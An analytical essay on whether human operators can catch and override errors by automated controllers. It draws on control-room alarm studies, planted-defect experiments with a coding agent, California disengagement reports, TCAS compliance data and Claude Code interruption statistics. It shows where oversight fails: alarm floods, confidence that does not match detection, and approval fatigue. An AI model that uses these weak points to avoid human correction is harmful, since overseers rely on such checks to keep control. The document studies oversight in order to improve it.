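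A deeper objection is that cutting alarms may not help at all, because it can deprive operators of information. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, makes this argument and cites a 1983 study of a fertiliser plant in which only 7 per cent of alarms led to an action. Operators may have been using the other 93 per cent to follow what the process was doing. The paper's main evidence is a 1989 experiment with a display that cut alarms by 80 per cent. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control.

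That experiment does not settle the matter, because the new display also changed the colour coding, and the researchers thought the extra actions might reflect better diagnosis. Stanton and colleagues' experiment is less relevant to the question than its title suggests. They asked 45 people who were not operators to pick out target messages from a scrolling list, with one message every 1, 4 or 8 seconds and targets making up 2, 6 or 10 per cent. Detection was worse at one message a second, but the share of targets made no difference. Even the slowest rate was 75 messages in ten minutes, more than twice the rate at which the professional pipeline operators fell behind, and participants only had to click a mouse to classify a message.

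The concern is still reasonable. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations can mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's state. On the column, a message that the steam valve has opened unusually far would usually require no action, so a review team following the standards would delete it as a nuisance. That would remove the only early sign that the policy was responding to a false temperature.

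### What a busy or a quiet log can prove

Alarm records are strongest as evidence that an override had little chance of working. If the policy began to misbehave at 02:14 and the log shows 34 new alarms between 02:10 and 02:20, alarms were reaching the operator at a rate at which professionals with no other duties fell behind. Hewitt and Andow note that 275 alarms arrived in the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery. A rule that let the operator overrule a controller would have been of very little use at such a moment.

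The analyst should check alarm priorities before drawing that conclusion, because the operators in both university studies kept up with urgent alarms while neglecting the others. At the benchmark mix, only one or two of 34 alarms would be high priority, so an operator might still reach the one that called for the override. If the plant has marked half its alarms as high priority, responding to those first no longer protects the operator from missing that one.

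A log with few alarms is weak evidence that an operator could have overridden the controller effectively. Alarms did not prevent an override, but the operator might still have been looking at the wrong screen, failed to recognise the fault or been unwilling to press the button. An operator who received one alarm an hour for ten years could be excellent or could have stopped paying attention. Only records of alarms that called for an override, together with the operator's responses, can help distinguish the two, and a console with few alarms produces few such records.

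### Errors that set off no alarm

A learned policy can make a serious mistake without triggering an alarm. The IEC standard describes the alarm system's primary function as notifying operators of abnormal process conditions or equipment malfunctions. A policy that chooses a bad valve position is not malfunctioning equipment, and every measurement may still be within its limits. In the case of the column's faulty thermometer, the log stays empty until the pressure alarm sounds. If the policy wastes steam, or lets through an impurity that no instrument measures, the log may stay empty permanently.

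A controller that holds measurements steady also lowers the alarm rate. The plant's alarm figures may therefore improve after the controller goes into service, even while it masks a growing fault. A manager could easily read the improvement as evidence that operators now have more capacity to intervene.

Engineers could add an alarm that compares the policy's valve position with the output of a simple model of the column. The IEC standard includes model-based alarms among its advanced methods. The alarm would add little to the operator's load, but the operator would have to believe it. Suppose the policy makes a serious error once in 1,000 hours and the comparison gives a false warning once in 10 hours, because the policy often differs from the simple model for good reason. The operator would then see about 100 false warnings for each real one. Stanton and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting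 that after false alarms, people first assume the next one is false too. The joined log would fill up with alarms that the operator acknowledged but did not act on, and not acting would be correct in nearly all of these cases.

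## Experiments on detecting and correcting automated errors

The most direct way to measure how often people catch a controller's errors is to plant errors and count how many they miss. An alarm log can show that an operator acknowledged a warning and did nothing, but it rarely shows whether the controller was wrong at the time. In a recent series of experiments on a simulated chemical plant, the researchers assumed that the AI was right, so the counts of missed errors have to come from studies of people supervising robots and software.

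### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people in two groups run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Both groups could read the plant's procedures on screen, and one group also saw a box of AI suggestions. To produce these suggestions, a probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and selected the relevant step of the procedure. If that step needed a number, such as a valve setting, the number came from a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the process back to its target. The participants still had to enter the number themselves.

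Each participant faced three failures, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. The participant had to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow by hand before air entered the tank and formed a flammable mixture. This was a real override, but of a conventional controller rather than the AI. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the participant had to bring in a slow backup. The last was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. Only a colleague in the plant could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

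The researchers recorded how soon participants acted, how long they took to recover, how closely they followed the prescribed settings and what happened to the plant. They also used questionnaires, eye tracking and smartwatches. Participants with AI suggestions acted and recovered faster than those without, kept closer to the prescribed settings, set off fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

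The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what the process was doing and where it was heading. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, a paper by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues from the same project, reports the same loss and attributes it to operators relying too much on the system's guidance. An operator who recovers the plant quickly by following instructions may understand less of what went wrong, and so be less able to notice a bad instruction.

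These findings call for some caution. The abstract of Abbas and colleagues' paper reports that awareness rose, while the results report that it fell. The two groups, of 23 and 25, add up to 48 participants, not the reported 47. An earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reports in its results that the group without AI performed better overall, but in its discussion that the group with AI did. It also describes the participants as students with limited knowledge of control rooms.

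Abbas and colleagues describe no run in which the suggestion was wrong. They treated the learned settings as optimal and counted any difference between a participant's setting and the suggested one as the participant's error, so someone who rightly distrusted a bad suggestion would have scored badly. The software also withheld any learned number that fell outside the probabilistic model's range and displayed the range instead. This is a sensible precaution in a plant, but it would have hidden some of the mistakes that an experiment on override most needs to include. The experiment shows how people take over from a failed pressure controller when given good advice, but not whether they would overrule bad advice.

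### More participants, and a flood of alarms

*Managing the unexpected*, the later paper that looked for predictors of correct alarm responses, also compares four versions of the same control room. Its 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and probably included many of the people in the earlier comparison. The first group had the basic system, the second had filtered and prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI.

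In the two simpler failures, people with the AI switched the nitrogen valve to manual and recovered sooner than those with only on-screen procedures. In the alarm flood, when operators were overloaded and short of time, the AI's advice was good but made almost no difference, except that people acknowledged more alarms. The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the three scenarios.

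Filtering the alarms seemed to help in the flood, where fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. This is weak evidence against the worry that removing alarms deprives operators of information they need, because the researchers made 31 statistical comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

Nuclear control rooms have a longer history of simulator research. Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision time both fell by 25 per cent. Like the formaldehyde results, these figures measure the benefit of an aid that works. To test whether operators would catch a faulty aid, an experimenter has to make it fail during a run and record whether they notice.

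### When people take over from a robot

A robot that is still learning makes many mistakes on its own, so experimenters don't need to introduce them. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a hand-held controller. The researchers scored each of the roughly 40,000 time steps of human control.

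To score a correction, the researchers needed to know how good each possible action was. They trained a reference controller for each task, together with a function that estimates the value of taking a given action and then behaving as well as possible. The robot earns a reward only when it completes the task, and each step of delay shrinks the reward by a constant factor γ, slightly below 1. The value of an action is therefore roughly

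value ≈ γ^n

where n is the number of steps to success after that action. Suppose γ is 0.99. If the robot's intended action would lead to success in 40 steps, its value is about 0.67. If the person's action would lead to success in 30 steps, its value is about 0.74, and the correction counts as an improvement. It need not be the best action available. One that led to success in 20 steps would be worth about 0.82.

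By this measure, people improved on the robot's action in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the average correction left the robot about 3.2 times as many steps from success as the best available action would have. They also scored whole stretches of human control, and 30 per cent of these ended further from success than they began.

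The scores depend on the reference controller, which may have undervalued some good corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that a task can have several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A person who starts on a different solution from the one the reference controller learned may get a worse score than they deserve.

People tended to intervene when the robot's progress had stalled over several steps. A single poor action did not seem to prompt them, since the robot's actions were about equally good just before a takeover and at other times. In held-out data, a model based on stalled progress identified 61 per cent of the moments of human control, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on poor actions. But only about 18 per cent of the moments flagged by the stalled-progress model were real interventions, so stalling explains only part of what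 people did. The protocol may also explain some of the pattern, because participants' role was to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

If control room operators also wait for progress to stall, they will catch some errors late and miss others. They would notice a column that stops purifying its product but would miss the policy with the faulty thermometer, because it appears on the screen to be making excellent progress.

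### Looking busy and missing the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to supervise a coding agent, software that writes and changes programs on request. Each person completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a planted defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and contained a planted silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or rewrite anything.

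Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, a catch rate of 39 per cent. They had usually done something to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
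| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by less targeted means, such as reading through the code.

The largest drop was from checking something to checking the right thing. In one task, the agent's code calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, nor would a sensible test of cancelled charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, an operator who opens the column's temperature trend ten times in an hour is still relying on the faulty thermometer. Comparing the temperature with the pressure might expose the fault.

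Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find the planted defect and fix it.

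Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat better, but only for comparing the same person's performance on different defects. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they caught. A survey showing that a plant's operators are confident of catching a bad controller is therefore very weak evidence that they would catch one.

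Visible activity was not a much better indicator of whether participants caught a defect. Those who caught one spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who did not (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they spent a larger share of that time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups. If the same holds in a control room, an operator who is working out a fault could log fewer actions than one who is missing it.

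The average catch rate of 39 per cent cannot be assumed to hold in other settings, because it depends on which defects were chosen. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The main results also lack a false override rate, which would require counting how often people damaged correct code. The order of the stages is more likely to apply elsewhere, because anyone supervising a machine has to produce or find the telling evidence before interpreting it.

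### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though one group had only seven people and the other six. How often participants used AI agents made no detectable difference. Success therefore apparently depended on skill at programming, which is the work that the agent takes over.

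The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), as Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and reduces the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. The column's operator used to adjust the steam and reflux many times a shift, and learned how long the column takes to respond. The policy now makes those adjustments. The operator takes over the valves only when something has gone wrong, which is when the column is hardest to control. A better policy fails less often, so the operator has had less recent practice when it does fail. The practice factor in the reliability formula is consistent with this.

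If the argument is right, people should recover less well from failures when the automation does more of the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) pools 18 experiments to examine this, ranking systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing or carrying out an action rather than gathering information, or if it does more within a stage. The formaldehyde plant's suggestion box therefore ranks below a policy that moves the valves itself.

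Johnson (2025) summarises the pooled result as a trade-off in which more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also reduces people's awareness of the situation and their ability to recover from failure. Bainbridge's argument predicts this outcome, but the result does not confirm that lost skill is the cause, because skill fades over months or years and an experimental session is too short for that. Participants who perform worse after a failure have more likely lost track of the process, or stopped checking it, than forgotten how to control it. Operators in a real plant would also lose practice, so the pooled results may understate the problem.

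There is less direct evidence that skills fade. In interviews before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues spoke to a student who said "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now wrote all the code, but this is one person's impression. Measuring how much skill operators lose would require a study that followed them for years, some with the automation and some without.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think that simple and complex systems differ in kind. They would rather derive design principles from complex settings. They were replying to Kaber, who had raised concerns about inconsistent trends among the individual experiments. Their objection is a good reason not to apply a number from a laboratory task to a control room. It weakens Bainbridge's reasoning less, because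 that reasoning was about industrial automation and does not depend on the pooled results.

### When intervention makes things worse

The pooled results also support a case against intervening. If more automation improves routine performance, a person who takes back control during routine operation will usually make things worse by adding a delay or a mistake. Training operators to override more readily could then do harm, and would do more as controllers became more reliable.

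Some experiments suggest that human overrides can fail to improve on the automated action. In the formaldehyde plant, participants whose settings strayed further from the AI's suggestions took longer to recover and tended to have worse outcomes. This may be partly because less able participants both strayed further and recovered more slowly. The evidence from the robot supervisors is clearer, since between 30 and 48 per cent of their corrections failed to improve on the action of a robot that was still learning. A fully trained robot would leave less to improve, so presumably a smaller share of corrections would be useful.

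But an override exists for the rare occasion when the controller is badly wrong, and average performance is a poor guide to that occasion. The value of an override depends on whether the operator can recognise the occasion and how much harm a mistaken override does. Cutting the steam to the column without good reason might spoil two hours of product, while failing to cut it when the thermometer is wrong could damage the column or injure someone. A plant could reasonably accept many needless overrides for each one that prevents an accident. How many it would have to accept depends on how rare the controller's errors are, as the formula linking catch rate to override rate shows.

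The case against intervening is much stronger when the override leaves a person running the process by hand. An operator who hasn't practiced for a year may well balance steam against reflux worse than a slightly faulty policy would. Plants have good reason to prefer overrides that bring the process to a known safe state, where one exists, because these demand less of the operator afterwards.

### What a laboratory leaves out

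In the simpler formaldehyde scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds into the run, so participants had no time to grow bored, and they knew they had come to deal with a problem. A column operator may wait two years for the policy's first serious error. Onnasch and colleagues note that people sometimes become complacent because highly reliable automation works properly for a long time before it first fails. An experiment with several failures in an afternoon can test each participant's response to a first failure only once.

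The coding experiment gives some idea of how quickly people adjust how carefully they check. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the catch rate for silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Visible failures also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If one correct task is enough to make people less careful, they could end up hardly checking at all after a year without failures.

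Researchers could learn more by bringing the same people back over weeks or months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly, and includes the formaldehyde experiment in its review. Even a study of several months would be short compared with an operator's working life.

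The experiments also lack production pressure, which could bias the results in either direction. One participant in the coding experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, so people might check more carefully when an error could hurt someone. But operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant can slow it down without missing a target or keeping customers waiting. A real operator who suspects the policy may wait another ten minutes before intervening because a tanker is already at the gate.

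Laboratory experiments are weakest at reproducing the decision to override. The robot supervisors had permission to take over whenever they liked, and the researchers wanted them to use it. The formaldehyde participants didn't need a supervisor's password or have to explain a spoiled shift. A plant can reproduce more of its own conditions by introducing faults when it is safe to do so and testing its own operators, but they too may guess that it is a test. An experimenter could also fine participants for every needless shutdown, but losing a few pounds is much less serious than needlessly stopping a real plant and having to work with the same people the next day.

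## How to read an override rate

Records of real operation have two advantages over laboratory studies: the operators have production targets to meet, and they aren't expecting a test. Analysts often reduce these records to an override rate, the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions, hours or decisions in which one was possible. This rate depends on how often the controller errs, how many of its errors the operator catches and how often the operator overrides it needlessly. A single number can't reveal all three, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean the controller is performing well.

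### One rate, two opposite cases

Let e be the controller's error rate, meaning the share of its decisions that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate and f the false override rate. The operator overrides a share c of the wrong decisions and a share f of the sound ones, which make up 1 − e of the total. Therefore

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If a share e of the controller's decisions are errors and the operator catches a share c of those errors, the missed errors make up e × (1 − c) of all decisions. This share is not in the override log.

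Suppose a learned policy controls each of two columns. On column A, the policy is wrong in 1 per cent of its decisions. The operator catches 90 per cent of these errors and overrides 0.1 per cent of the sound decisions. On column B, the policy is wrong in 10 per cent of its decisions. The operator catches 10 per cent of these errors and never overrides a sound decision.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Column A | Column B |
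|---|---|---|
| Errors by the policy | 10 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 9 | 10 |
| Sound decisions overridden | about 1 | 0 |
| Total overrides | about 10 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 90 |

Both operators override 1 per cent of decisions, but 90 times as many errors get through on column B. A manager who checked only the overrides would think that column B had the better operator, because every override there was justified, while about one in ten on column A was needless.

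To separate the two cases, a reviewer has to examine decisions that the operator left alone. A random sample of 100 such decisions would contain about nine errors on column B and most likely none on column A. The reviewer can then work out the other rates. If a share p of the overrides were justified and a share m of the untouched decisions were wrong, then

error rate = override rate × p + (1 − override rate) × m

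and the catch rate is the override rate times p, divided by the error rate.

The reviewer needs better information than the operator had. A reviewer who relied on the column's faulty thermometer would mark the policy's worst decisions as sound. Sampling stops working when errors are very rare. If the policy errs once in 100,000 decisions, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no errors. The plant can then insert errors deliberately, as in the coding experiment. Of ten inserted errors, the operator of column A would catch about nine and the operator of column B about one.

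A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the rate on column A drops from 1 per cent to 0.55 per cent over a year. The policy may have halved its error rate while the operator stayed as alert as before, or the operator may have become less alert, catching 45 per cent of errors instead of 90. If the policy improved, the errors that get through fall from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 decisions, but if the operator became less alert, they rise to 5.5.

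The formula also shows why overrides look worse as a controller gets better. With column A's figures, the operator makes about one needless override for every nine useful ones. If the policy improved until it erred once in 10,000 decisions and the operator did not change, there would be about 11 needless overrides for every useful one. A manager who saw that more than 90 per cent of overrides were needless might discourage overriding, and would then lose the useful overrides too.

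### Choosing what to count

The same override can be described by four different figures, all of them correct. Suppose the policy makes one decision a minute, and in one week the operator switches it off once, for two hours. That is one override per roughly 10,000 decisions. It is also an override in one of the week's 21 eight-hour shifts, or 4.8 per cent. If the column had two upsets that week and the operator stepped in during one of them, the rate per upset is 50 per cent. The policy's service factor, the share of running time for which it was switched on, is 98.8 per cent.

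The rate per upset is the most relevant to safety, because most of the 10,000 decisions came in quiet minutes when nobody would have considered overriding. But somebody has to define an upset, and a broad definition will lower the rate.

Persistent errors cause a similar difficulty. If the policy holds the steam valve too far open for half an hour, it makes 30 wrong decisions. An operator who switches the policy off in the last minute has caught either one wrong decision out of 30 or the whole episode, depending on which is counted. The formula works with either unit, provided that every rate in it uses the same one.

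The analyst also has to decide which events are overrides. If the policy switched itself off after losing a measurement, the log might show the same mode change as if the operator had switched it off, even though no human overrode it. An operator who narrowed the policy's limits would have overridden it without changing the mode.

### Safety drivers in California

California has one of the best-known public records of people overriding a machine. Since 2014 it has required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state calls these events disengagements. Test cars drove more than nine million miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The previous year's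 total was about 4.5 million, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), down from over nine million the year before that.

In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated the average distance between takeovers for three companies.

| Company, 2025 | Test miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
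|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

The group misread an average when it claimed that Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If takeovers came at random, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

Nuro's takeovers per mile more than tripled in a year, from a 2024 average of one every 2,044 miles (103 takeovers in 210,544 miles). Consumer Watchdog treats this as evidence of unproven technology, and it may be right. But the rate would also have risen if Nuro had moved its tests to harder streets, started testing a new vehicle or told its drivers to take over at the first doubt. More cautious drivers would have made the tests safer, even though the company's record looked worse. The companies' reports describe the circumstances of each takeover, so an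 analyst could look for a change in routes or causes, but they don't show how many errors the drivers missed.

Comparisons over longer periods are no easier to interpret. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per takeover in the year to November 2020. Waymo's 2025 figure is about a third lower, though higher than its 2024 figure. The drop since 2020 more likely reflects a change in the kind of driving the reports cover than a decline in the cars' reliability. The reports leave out all driving under deployment permits, which companies need to offer a service to the public. A company that moves its easier routes into public service will be left testing on the harder ones.

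Disengagement is also poorly defined. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that each company decides what counts as one. The count includes both failures that the technology detected and occasions when the driver took over unprompted, and only the unprompted takeovers clearly measure the driver's vigilance. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

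In 2026 California decided to stop requiring companies to report every deactivation of the automated mode, including voluntary, routine and precautionary ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the resulting figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had collectively opposed expanding the reports, arguing that other measures had a more direct connection with safety, and the department agreed. Under the new rules, a company reports a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April that the rules had been adopted, with some provisions taking effect later.

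The new count is meant to exclude false overrides and keep the errors that drivers caught, but it may exclude some of those errors too. If a driver takes over because the car is about to pass a cyclist too closely, and every component is working as designed, the company has to judge whether that was a system failure. It has an interest in deciding that it wasn't. The count also still omits failures that drivers did not respond to.

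Other parts of the new rules partly fill that gap by requiring companies to report crashes, driverless cars that become immobilised, and hard braking. A braking event qualifies if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Crashes and hard braking can reveal an error even if the safety driver noticed nothing. But the department dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each braking event, because it considered the work burdensome.

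The state wanted to know whether the cars were safe, and its criticism of the old measure is fair for that purpose. The change is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether safety drivers can and do override the cars, because even a needless precautionary takeover shows that the driver was watching and willing to act.

### Pilots and collision-avoidance commands

If an operator supervising the column does nothing, the policy stays in control. In a cockpit, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb, descend or level off. The pilots normally have to carry out this command themselves, so doing nothing overrides it. Inattention therefore lowers the apparent override rate in a control room but raises it in a cockpit.

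Overriding the machine is also usually the wrong choice here. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells pilots to follow the command promptly even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. *TCAS RA Survey*, an online research summary, says the international rule is to follow every command unless doing so would put the aircraft at risk. Most overrides are therefore false overrides, and a high override rate is a bad sign.

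The available figures differ widely. For EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Michalski and Drozdowski examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). They could assess 1,032 initial commands that lasted at least 8 seconds. Eight seconds after the command, pilots were not following it correctly in 62.1 per cent of cases. But EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), based on a survey of 3,800 pilots, concluded that pilots failed to follow about 11 per cent of commands.

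Much of the gap comes from the radar study's strict definition of following. Its first method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the speed the command required, regardless of the aircraft's earlier vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS commands a descent. The standard allowance gives the pilot 5 seconds to react and then assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. After 8 seconds the aircraft is descending at about 450 feet a minute. The method requires about 1,200, which the aircraft would reach only after about 9.6 seconds, so it counts a standard response as too weak.

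Michalski and Drozdowski devised a second method after experts raised this objection. It counts pilots as following a command if they have changed their vertical speed as much as the standard allowance permits, with some tolerance for radar error. By this method, 55.0 per cent were following the command after 8 seconds, and another 31.4 per cent were responding in the right direction but too weakly. The share moving in the opposite direction fell from 34 per cent to 1 per cent. Most of these "opposite" cases had been commands to level off, and the first method counted an aircraft as disobeying if it was still climbing, even if it had begun to slow its climb. The main figures for the two methods come from slightly different sets of commands, but this explains very little of the change, because a fuller breakdown in the same study implies 54.5 per cent for the second method.

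The share of pilots who did not follow the command therefore depends on what the analyst counts:

| What counts as not following | Share of commands |
|---|---|
| Wrong vertical speed after 8 seconds | 62% |
| Wrong response, after allowing time to react and accelerate | 45% |
| No response, or a change in the wrong direction | 10% |
| Pilots' own accounts in the survey | about 11% |

The last two figures nearly match, which suggests that different definitions could explain almost the whole gap. But the match may be partly luck, because the survey covered commands that pilots could not follow or did not follow precisely, so weak responses should have counted. Perhaps pilots reported the commands they remembered disregarding and did not know that some of their other responses had been too slow or too gentle. Radar can detect a weak response that the pilot does not report, but it cannot show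 whether the response was deliberate.

The samples also differ, and the effect of that difference is harder to estimate. The survey asked pilots from many countries to remember five years of flying, while the radar study covered one year in one region. Pilots volunteered for the survey, and some may not have wanted to admit breaking a rule, which would make 11 per cent too low. On the other hand, the survey included commands that ended before the pilot could respond, which accounted for 15 per cent of the reasons for not following, while the radar study excluded commands shorter than 8 seconds. Somebody would have to compare pilots' accounts with recordings of the same flights to separate these effects.

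It is easy to use the wrong denominator when reporting the survey's results. Of the 3,800 respondents, 194 reported not following at least one command. That is 5.1 per cent of all respondents, but 14.7 per cent of the 1,321 who had received a command and answered the question. EUROCONTROL estimated that these 194 pilots had not followed 229 commands, out of at least 2,048 that the 1,321 pilots had received. This gives 11 per cent of commands. *TCAS RA not followed*, a poster that EUROCONTROL and IATA published about the survey, gives the result as 15 per cent of commands, but that figure is the percentage of pilots.

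Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 35 per cent. The lowest came from keyword searches of databases. The highest came from data collected in 2011 and included 21 percentage points for cases with an inappropriate vertical speed. Excluding those cases lowers it to 14 per cent, much closer to the survey's figure.

The reasons pilots gave show that most, but not all, of these overrides were mistakes. In the survey, 45 per cent of the reasons for not following a command were that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by sight. *TCAS RA Survey* does not accept this as valid, but estimates that about 38 per cent of the cases might have been legitimate, for example because the aircraft was close to the ground or the command ended too soon.

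A crew that can see the other aircraft can still misjudge its path. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet whose crew received a command to climb while approaching an airport. They had a small Cessna in sight and kept descending, not realising it was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the command would have separated them by more than 250 feet vertically.

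Even so, the radar data provide only weak direct evidence that following commands increased the distance between aircraft. When TCAS commanded a descent in a close encounter, the average vertical gap was 407 feet if pilots followed the command correctly and 295 feet if they responded too weakly, but these averages come from only 4 and 12 cases, respectively. For some commands to level off, the gap was widest when pilots appeared to disobey. Michalski and Drozdowski warn against concluding that disobedience was safer, because many of those pilots did respond, but after the 8-second mark.

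### Interrupting a coding agent

Software companies can log far more overrides. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could change the settings to approve all actions automatically. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

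Experienced users were more likely both to approve everything automatically and to interrupt the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

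Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because a user who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. The trade publication The Decoder played down the rise, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four turns in a hundred.

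Users don't always interrupt an agent to correct it. In 32 per cent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17 per cent, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input regardless of how well they supervise.

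The override rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose, for illustration, that a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain ten. If the new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9 per cent, the rate per turn rises with experience, but the rate per action falls from 1 to 0.9 interruptions per 100 actions.

Counting only interruptions also misses the overrides that new users make by refusing permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later product announcement, reports that users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve an action. If a turn contained five requests and each had a 3 per cent chance of rejection, about 14 per cent of turns would include at least one rejection. A user who switched to automatic approval could therefore interrupt the agent more often but override it less often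 overall.

The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between them and beginners may come from the kind of person who uses the product that heavily, rather than from what they learned by using it.

Other figures suggest that people supervise less closely as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Inside the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled over the same period, so improvement in the agent could reasonably explain the fall. But the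 company used Claude itself to judge success, and the figures do not show how many errors employees missed.

Approving every action is not necessarily good supervision either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. For the August announcement, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

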